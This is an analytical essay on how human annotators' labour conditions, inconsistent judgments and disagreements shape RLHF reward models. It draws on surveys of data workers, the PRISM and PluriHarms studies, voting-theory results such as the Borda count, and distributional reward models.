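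Some of its rules were cautious. The chatbot was not to give definitive legal, medical or financial advice with phrases like "I recommend", so an annotator who likes plain advice might have to mark down an answer she prefers. Other rules were remarkably loose. Despite a ban on hate speech, the chatbot could, on request, write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A contractor who moved from this document to Surge's would have to reverse her judgment on similar requests.

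The document also permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Reuters asked Meta about this in early August 2025. By the time the story ran on August 14, Meta had removed those passages and called them erroneous, but it had not revised others that Reuters raised. In September, Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* described the guidelines that contractors were reportedly using. These barred romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, but still allowed discussion of abuse as a topic.

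Meta's standards defined which answers were acceptable, with a warning that these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor comparing two acceptable answers could still have preferred the decent one. But she had no grounds under the old text for marking the other as a violation, which the new text required her to do.

The written rule on adults flirting with children changed within two weeks that August, though contractors' views presumably did not. Annotators could apply the new rule from the next working day, so a guideline revision can alter the moral content of new labels much faster than a change in annotators' views. Old labels still train the reward model to favor what the old rule allowed unless a developer finds and removes them.

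## Piecework conditions and the quality of moral judgments

Guidelines set out how an annotator should judge an answer, but her pay and deadlines affect how long she can spend on it. Unions, reporters and campaign groups have documented these working conditions in some detail. There is much less evidence on how the conditions affect labels, and hardly any of it concerns moral questions.

### Pay and unpaid hours

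Annotators' pay varies widely. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news report, describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five labeling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, offered experts in fields such as biology $30 to $50 an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

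The fullest account of ordinary US workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity published in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said their employer paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $11.75 an hour. In addition, 26 percent got no pay for training, and 53 percent got none for the tests that decide who qualifies for a project.

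The union and TechEquity both campaign on the issue, and they found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reach unhappy workers more easily. Their respondents also included search raters and content writers as well as people who compare chatbot answers. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also reports unpaid time, citing a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes the work as essential but largely precarious. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, but that doesn't show how many hours it counts.

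Better pay does not make the work secure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that even specialists earning $150 an hour or more are expendable. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), follows a writer called Katya who signed up with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

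Katya's next contract came with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening. Having just lost one job without warning, she took it and worked until she had to sleep. She assessed chatbot conversations, many apparently with Malaysian and Vietnamese users practicing their English. She had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, which is partly a moral judgment, and she made some of these judgments while exhausted.

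### Time limits, reviewers and suspensions

Of the workers in the union's survey, 69 percent had an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, described getting paid for five minutes when a video took ten to review. At a nominal $15 an hour, that cuts the real rate to $7.50. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for anyone who had not finished.

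Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his mother, who is in the hospital, that her dog has died. The chatbot writes two answers of 600 words each. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read both. If she is paid for an estimated five minutes, she has no paid time left to think about the mother. She could skim both answers and pick the one with the kinder opening, or she could skip the task. More than 60 percent of the surveyed workers had skipped or passed on tasks because the time was too short. If careful annotators skip the long and difficult cases, labels for those cases will come disproportionately from people willing to rush, though the survey did not measure this.

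Workers also have to maintain a score, often without knowing how their employer calculates it. Only 14 percent of respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months, received what looked like an automated reply, and regained access because a manager intervened.

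Workers who disagree with a reviewer can receive lower scores. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise marked down their response, and that managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of properly addressing an appeal. The worker also complained that the company called subjective projects objective. A Texas worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, reported that raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using instructions that did not cover the range of answers they saw.

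This gives annotators a reason to hide a minority view. Say an annotator thinks the man should tell his mother about the dog now, but she expects 70 percent of reviewers to think he should wait. She can expect a reviewer to mark her honest label wrong 70 percent of the time, but the opposite label only 30 percent of the time. If she chooses the opposite label, it records her guess about the reviewers, even if the guidelines asked for her own opinion. Academic projects can create the same incentive. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) raised one group's pay from $15 to $18 an hour for working fast and getting good agreement scores.

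Some of the material is also distressing. A Telus worker reported watching videos of people dying and cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Scale AI says it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier's tracking of its workers. Scale rejected the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

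### Experiments on pay, speed and fatigue

None of these accounts compares the labels that people produce under good and bad conditions. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter from US legislators warning that low wages and constant surveillance put the quality of AI systems at risk. Many workers share this view, which is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result.

For simpler tasks, experiments mostly support the view that piecework conditions affect the quality of judgments. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, summarizes research on pay and time. Flat payment per item rewards speed over accuracy and gives slow, careful people a very low effective wage. Bonuses for accuracy can help if the criteria are clear. Long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and make responses more variable. Tight deadlines push people toward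 superficial judgments and may raise agreement, because everyone falls back on the same shortcut. A developer who saw agreement rise after shortening the deadline could easily mistake this for an improvement in quality.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives mixed evidence on whether slower work is more accurate. Participants corrected annotations that the researchers presented as AI suggestions, some of which contained planted errors. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. People who took longer overall were more accurate, although they also changed more things that were already right. Yet the average time was 55 seconds for both accurate and inaccurate annotations. Perhaps conscientious people both work slowly and do well, in which case giving careless people more time might not help much. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling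 errors but only 31 percent of errors that required a conceptual grasp of the rules, and moral judgment presumably has more in common with catching the conceptual errors.

Three annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) went from about 20 seconds per tweet during training to under nine by the sixth batch. The tweets they agreed on took about as long as the ones they disagreed on, and the paper concludes that speed and quality developed independently. But all three gave the same label to longer and longer runs of tweets. They may have been labeling out of habit, or the later tweets may have been more alike.

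In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Leaving out the fastest annotator, a professional reader with an English degree, changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, so a practiced reader's quick judgments may be good ones.

Other researchers have paid for slower work. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid annotators by the hour to find contradictions between scientific peer reviews, and capped the work at six hours a day. Each pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes. The study had no comparison group on piece rates, so the benefit of these conditions is unknown.

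Rushing and fatigue therefore seem to do some harm, but how much depends on the task and the person, and none of these tasks asked for moral judgments. In most of them, a researcher could also check whether an annotator's answer was wrong. There is no answer key when an annotator takes 40 seconds to decide whether the man should tell his mother about the dog, so a researcher has to ask whether the label reflects an opinion the annotator actually holds.

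### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have worried since the 1960s about people answering questions on which they have no opinion. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews that asked the same people the same political questions more than once. On several issues, a person's earlier answer was a poor predictor of the later one. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues and had answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and annotators may also give them because they may not get paid for leaving a question blank.

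Labels can look consistent even when many of them reflect non-attitudes. Suppose 60 percent of annotators have a settled view on a comparison and always repeat it, while 40 percent pick at random each time. Half of the random pickers will repeat themselves by chance, so 80 percent of all annotators will give the same label twice, even though 40 percent of the labels reflect no opinion.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in "The Construction of Preference" (1995). People often have no existing preference to report, so they build one from whatever seems relevant at that moment. The result can depend on how someone asks. People may choose one option over another and then assign a higher value to the option they rejected, and they react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, even though the two are equivalent.

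Suppose an annotator is comparing the two messages to the brother who owes 800 dollars. If she first notices that message A mentions their parents, she may think about family pressure and choose B. If she first notices the months of silence, she may think about fairness and choose A. She could give sincere reasons for either choice, so her choice isn't random, and it carries some information about what matters to her. But a reward model trained on that one label would preserve a judgment she might not have made the next morning.

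### Measuring inconsistency in two datasets

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in existing data. Most RLHF datasets are useless for this because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. The researchers used PRISM, the international collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, a newer set of judgments about harm.

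In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people recruited on Prolific rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Participants were asked to use their own values to rate anything in between. A language model had written milder and more harmful versions of thousands of prompts, and the team deliberately chose mostly borderline ones.

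Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variance in these ratings, compared with 27 percent for features of the prompts. Traits explained about 7 percent when interactions between them were included. People with more experience of toxic material online tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Contractors see a lot of such material, so the work might shift their judgments, but this correlation cannot establish that it does.

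Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as conflicting when its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM conflicts involved identical chatbot answers. In the rest, participants scored different text, which may have deserved different scores. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55 percent of about 44,000 similar pairs, but this count probably includes many pairs of different answers to one prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

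The PluriHarms count has a similar flaw. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harm. Going by the definitions in their appendix, participants in about 106 of the 240 conflicts gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

### Conflicting ratings of identical content

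A stricter test used the 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted it by its likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
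| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the answer | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes give the same content very different scores, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the conflicts. Most of the 44 cases are not about morals. Eighteen were generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and they classified all 18 as non-attitudes. Only four had value-laden content, and they classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine but unsettled.

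The coders could have missed non-attitudes on moral questions, because they used that category mainly where they could not imagine anyone having a preference, as with a reply to "Hello". Converse found non-attitudes on political questions, where people could easily have had opinions but many did not. An annotator who had never thought about assisted dying and clicked at random would probably have been coded as having a constructed preference.

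### Wording and the majority label

PluriHarms offers better evidence on moral judgment because every rating concerns harm. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in three of the seven pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Participants scored the prompts in these pairs within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent.

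The average does not show how much the results varied by topic. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5 percent of participants gave scores more than 30 points apart. The figure was 22 percent for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24 percent for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, including one person who scored them 100 and 0.

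Most participants presumably don't know what boron does in a reactor, so they had to judge each request by how alarming it sounded. The version about ignoring alarms averaged 79.6, and the version about suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably object that one version sounds more like sabotage than the other. But that difference can't easily explain a gap of 100 points.

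In the four pairs where the researcher saw a difference in harm, 7.9 percent of participants' scores put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a more graphic version in which they injure it over several days.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across prompts in general, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. Across all annotators, the correlation between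 inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

However, the ratio has a weakness, because PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on the same theme. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions children will look more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about playground safety and 95 to a question about grooming, although the second has judged more carefully. This might partly explain why strict annotators scored as more consistent.

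To test how filtering out inconsistent annotators affects majority harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels (about 11 percent) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but that figure seems to be the two counts added together.

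Even 11 percent would matter if it held for moral comparisons in commercial data. But labels on borderline prompts change easily, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many would have changed if they had dropped a random half of the annotators instead.

### Whether noise averages out

The usual defense of RLHF is that individual mistakes cancel out over many labels. This is true of random clicking. Suppose again that 60 percent of annotators have settled views, and that three-quarters of those prefer B, while the other 40 percent choose at random. B then gets 65 percent of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B still scores higher than A, though its lead shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.62.

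If the 40 percent are in a hurry and 90 percent of them pick A because it is longer, B's share falls to 49 percent and A narrowly wins, even though most people with a settled view preferred B. More labels would only make the reward model more likely to favor the wrong option. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real inconsistency also skews judgments in one direction, because their less consistent annotators were more permissive. That evidence is weaker if the ratio partly counts careful distinctions as inconsistency.

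A developer could also use a richer model of noise. For example, each annotator could have her own reliability, k:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (r(B) − r(A))))

For an annotator who clicks at random, k is 0, the formula always gives 50 percent, and her labels have no effect on the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different failures need different remedies, so a developer should discard non-attitudes, ask a better question where the wording shaped the answer, and keep real disagreements. A single k per person would also miss that an annotator can have firm views on family debts and none on nuclear reactors, and it would not correct for people who reliably prefer the longer answer.

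The evidence mostly suggests that the inconsistency doesn't come mainly from a few careless annotators. In PluriHarms, it varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. Age, education, income, politics and psychological traits predicted little or none of it, and it varied more between harm themes than between people. Ghafouri and colleagues also state that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, though they give no figures for that group. Developers therefore can't expect to solve the problem by screening applicants.

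Nobody has yet shown how any of this affects a trained reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve a reward model. PluriHarms participants rated prompts rather than answers, so their scores are only indirectly related to the comparisons that a reward model learns from.

### How much to blame piecework

Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that piecework is not the only cause of conflicting scores. Participants gave such scores even though academic teams collected both datasets, wanted participants' own views, and had no vendor's reviewers telling them what to think. A developer who paid everyone well and removed the timers would probably still collect some labels from people who had no opinion, or who had formed one while reading the question.

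The results do not rule out an effect of piecework either. Prolific participants also work for money, and rating 150 prompts for harm is repetitive. No one has compared answers to the same moral questions under commercial and relaxed conditions, so the share of inconsistency that comes from hurry is unknown.

Working conditions could also distort labels without making them inconsistent. Time pressure probably makes annotators contradict themselves more often, but fear of a bad review may make them more consistent. An annotator who always gives the answer she thinks the reviewer wants will give the same answer when asked again, so tests of consistency would not detect that her labels don't reflect her own judgment.

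An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning annotators to hourly or per-task pay, with and without reviewers' scores, and repeating some moral comparisons after a delay. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. To identify annotators who chose the answers they expected reviewers to approve, the researchers would also have to ask them some of the same questions privately, with no consequences for their answers.

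## How disagreement among annotators becomes one score

Even if every label recorded the annotator's real opinion, annotators would still disagree. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training reduces their disagreement about two answers to the difference between two scores.

### From a modest majority to near-uniform answers

In the earlier example, a man's mother is in the hospital and his dog has died. Answer A advises him to tell her now, and answer B advises him to wait until she is home. If 60 percent of annotators choose A and 40 percent choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula matches this split exactly if A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. No information about the split is lost at this point, since anyone with the two scores could calculate it.

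As with the messages to the brother, the minority's preferred answer mostly disappears once developers train the language model against the scores. If the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the odds of A over B in the exact solution are exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. About 98 percent of the time, the finished model advises the man to tell his mother now.

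*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the example is at the mild end. Even at 0.1, an 80 percent majority becomes 99.9999 percent, and at 0.01 a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2.

The result also depends on the language model's starting probabilities. If the model had begun nine times as likely to advise waiting as to advise A, training on the same labels would still leave it advising A 86.5 percent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model would not remove either distortion, because both come from the penalty. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically vanish.

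Some amplification is useful. If everyone really favored A and the votes for B were slips, 98 percent would be closer to the truth than 60, and Slocum and colleagues accept that overweighting the majority can remove such noise. It's also not obvious that a model should match the annotators' proportions. If it did, two men with the same question could get opposite advice at random. An answer that explains the case for each choice might serve them better, but training can favor such an answer only if the model produces it and the reward model scores it highly.

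Developers who do want to match the proportions can change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues split it into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. They found that a setting short of full proportionality worked best. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that rewards variety. They measured the gap between the trained model's answers and the preferences implied by the reward model, where zero is a perfect match. Their method reduced this gap from 2.23 to 1.57 for one of Meta's Llama models and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

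### How an answer can lose the vote and get the top score

A reward model encodes the majority's view when annotators compare only two answers, but it may not when there are three.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They proved that if developers sample all pairs of answers evenly and have unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that adds up each option's share of the vote against every other option.

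Suppose annotators also see answer C, which advises the man to tell his mother that the dog is fine. This time 55 percent rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 percent would rather lie to her than upset her now, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell her now | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B: wait | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
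| C: say the dog is fine | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A wins its votes against both B and C, but B gets the highest reward. Fitting the formula to these shares puts B about 0.53 points above A, which implies that 63 percent of annotators would choose B over A, although only 45 percent did. No set of three scores can reproduce all three votes, and B's unanimous win over C raises its score. With β at 0.1, and if the model was equally likely to give each answer before this training, the finished model would give B, the advice to wait, more than 99 percent of the time. A would need the support of more than two-thirds of the annotators to get the highest reward.

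The result also depends on which answers annotators compare. If nobody had compared B with C, A would have scored highest. Candidates in an election are fixed before anyone votes, but in RLHF a language model writes the answers, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this model changes while developers are still collecting data. A model that often suggested white lies would give annotators more chances to reject them in favor of answers like B, whose scores would rise.

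Several other papers also find that RLHF can go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue as their favorite color, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head, though not when people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds violations of majority rule even with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, so uneven sampling is not the cause.

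*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a contrary result, a 2025 proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, which is common in practice. But a reward model generalizes across similar prompts, so the labels of many annotators still combine, and it isn't clear which of the two results better describes a real dataset. The same paper cites a proof that, under general preferences, a large annotator pool will almost certainly contain a cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the reward model has no majority winner to encode within that cycle.

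The Borda count can still be a reasonable rule. In the example, 45 percent of annotators think telling the mother now is the worst option, while nobody thinks that about waiting, and a family might reasonably settle on B for that reason. But the rule gives annotators a reason to lie about their rankings. If the 55 percent pretended to prefer C to B, the scores would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and their favorite would win. Few contractors know enough about the other labels to try this, but an organized group might.

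### Strength of feeling and the date of a label

A comparison records which answer an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. When asked, most say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little reading but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

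The date of a label is also hidden context, a possible case that Siththaranjan and colleagues mention. Suppose a developer pools two equal batches of labels on the question about the dog, and 70 percent of annotators chose A over B in the older batch but only 40 percent did in the newer one. The pooled share is 55 percent, so A scores higher. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the finished model gives A about 88 percent of the time, although most of the recent annotators preferred B.

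### What developers do with disagreement before training

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator, because a second would have cost more. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a single label has a 40 percent chance of recording the minority view, and it looks the same as a label everyone would have agreed on. A reward model can partly recover the split from similar prompts, but there often won't be enough of them, with perhaps 365 requests for moral judgment in the whole training set. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that repeated labels would help identify where contractors disagreed. They also suggested that the average preference might be the wrong target for text that mainly affects a minority group.

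Developers who collect several labels often reduce them to one by majority vote, which amplifies the majority before the reward model is trained. On questions that split people 60 to 40, a majority vote of five annotators favors the more popular side 68 percent of the time. This widens the score gap from 0.41 to 0.77 and, with β at 0.1, reduces the minority's share of the answers from about 2 percent to 0.05 percent.

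Another common step is to remove contested items. Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering or downweighting them as part of current practice. The main release of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in Nvidia's series, excludes samples with high disagreement. This is sensible if the disagreement comes from carelessness. But a reward model trained on the remaining items will still score answers about assisted dying or family debts, by extrapolating from cases on which annotators agreed.

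Ali and colleagues tested the effect of these choices by training models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. At least two people had rated each answer, and about three on average. They gave differing ratings in 85.3 percent of cases across all five scales, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. The figures below are averages over seven models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
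|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

The last result is partly due to the amount of data, since full agreement was so rare that this method probably left only about 260 of the 1,761 items. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both reduce each item to one rating, and averaging still did clearly better. A majority vote on ratings of 2, 2 and 5 discards the objector's 5, which an average would still partly reflect. However, lower toxicity is only one result, and the experiment did not measure whether the models' answers reflected minority views any better.

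### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured annotator disagreement most directly, in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, which had been public only in combined form. They counted a pair of answers as contested if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's were contested.

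Most of the disagreement was not about morals. Among the contested MultiPref pairs that the researchers examined, length was a factor in 38 percent and formatting in 20 percent. Safety was a factor in 16 percent. For example, annotators disagreed over whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet. In 20 percent, they disagreed over which of two refusals was better. Neither safety nor the choice between refusals was a factor in the HelpSteer2 cases. Outright errors in the answers were a factor in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, so it would be a mistake to treat all disagreement in either dataset as error.

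Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority labels and measured the probability the models assigned to the higher-scoring answer in new pairs. On MultiPref, this averaged 79 percent when annotators had agreed, 80 percent when they had not, and 82 percent when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly lower for contested pairs, at 72 percent compared with 75 percent. Training on every individual label lowered these probabilities everywhere but hardly helped the model distinguish contested pairs from those on which annotators agreed.

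The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicates that annotators disagree about them. Each test compared a strongly contested pair of responses with a pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing would identify the contested pair half the time. In single-score models, including two large public ones, choosing the pair with the smaller gap was right between 40 and 49 percent of the time. The tests used only a few hundred pairs, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that a small gap indicates disagreement.

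This partly weakens the first example, in which a gap of 0.405 preserves a 60-to-40 split. The gap does so only if the reward model has learned that split for the question at hand. Someone who sees a gap of that size can't tell whether it reflects a divided public or a small difference in quality that everyone noticed. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73 percent of those they agreed on.

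### Reward models that keep the spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer in place of a single score. In the simplest version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate can then have the same mean as a bland one but a larger σ. Comparisons alone don't fully determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every σ, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding coarse labels for the quality of individual answers. Other versions predict a probability for each of several score levels, or combine several reward models.

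Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the first two versions on HH-RLHF's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The "cautious" rows rank answers by a score near the bottom of the predicted range:

| Reward model | Favored the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
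|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, and the jailbreak rate rose. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which nearly gives a veto to whichever group of annotators likes an answer least. That is a good policy for requests for bomb recipes, but on the question about the dog it would count heavily against telling the mother now, because 45 percent of annotators ranked that answer last. A developer who switches to a distributional model can see the judgments being combined, but still has to choose how to combine them.

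In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, distributional models were also better than single-score models at detecting contested pairs. Their mean-and-variance model identified them 62 percent of the time on MultiPref, and a model that predicted score levels reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. These rates are better than guessing, but not reliable enough for any single question. The mean-and-variance model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the single-score models.

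A newer design, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), doesn't assume any particular shape for the range of scores. It generates many possible scores for an answer by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, much as image generators do. In the paper's analysis of individual ratings from HelpSteer2, 28 percent of answers had helpfulness scores that fell into separate clusters, and 24 percent had both low and high scores. A mean and a variance describe such cases poorly, because the mean can fall where no one's rating is.

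The model's scores split into separate groups for 63.2 percent of the answers that people gave both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6 percent of the answers on which people roughly agreed. For standard RLHF, Wang and colleagues average the sampled scores into one number, so the language model gets no information about the disagreement.

Developers can also give the reward model a group label as an extra input, or train a separate model for each group. Ali and colleagues provide a simple example of the second approach, having trained models on different groups' ratings. Changing the group had narrow effects. Using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness. A single score for conservatives or for women also still combines differing judgments within that group, just as a single score for everyone does.

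Both approaches preserve disagreement as it stood when the annotators did their work, and neither adds the date as an input. If a distributional model predicts two clusters of scores for an answer, the clusters could represent two groups that persistently disagree, or one population that changed its mind during data collection. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers need repeated judgments to separate stable differences between annotators from ambiguous items and changes in context. Even a reward model with the date as an input would need labels collected after a change in opinion to detect it.

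## What reward models value and what they take from pretraining

Researchers can study a reward model without seeing the labels it was trained on, by writing several answers to a question and comparing the scores the model gives them. Leading developers rarely release their reward models, so these audits mostly cover ones that anyone can download.

### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven open reward models matched the opinions of different groups of people. The main comparison used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into shares:

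share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. If the answers "good", "neither" and "bad" score 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives them shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Compared with a group that split 50, 30 and 20 percent, these shares would score 0.86 on Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match.

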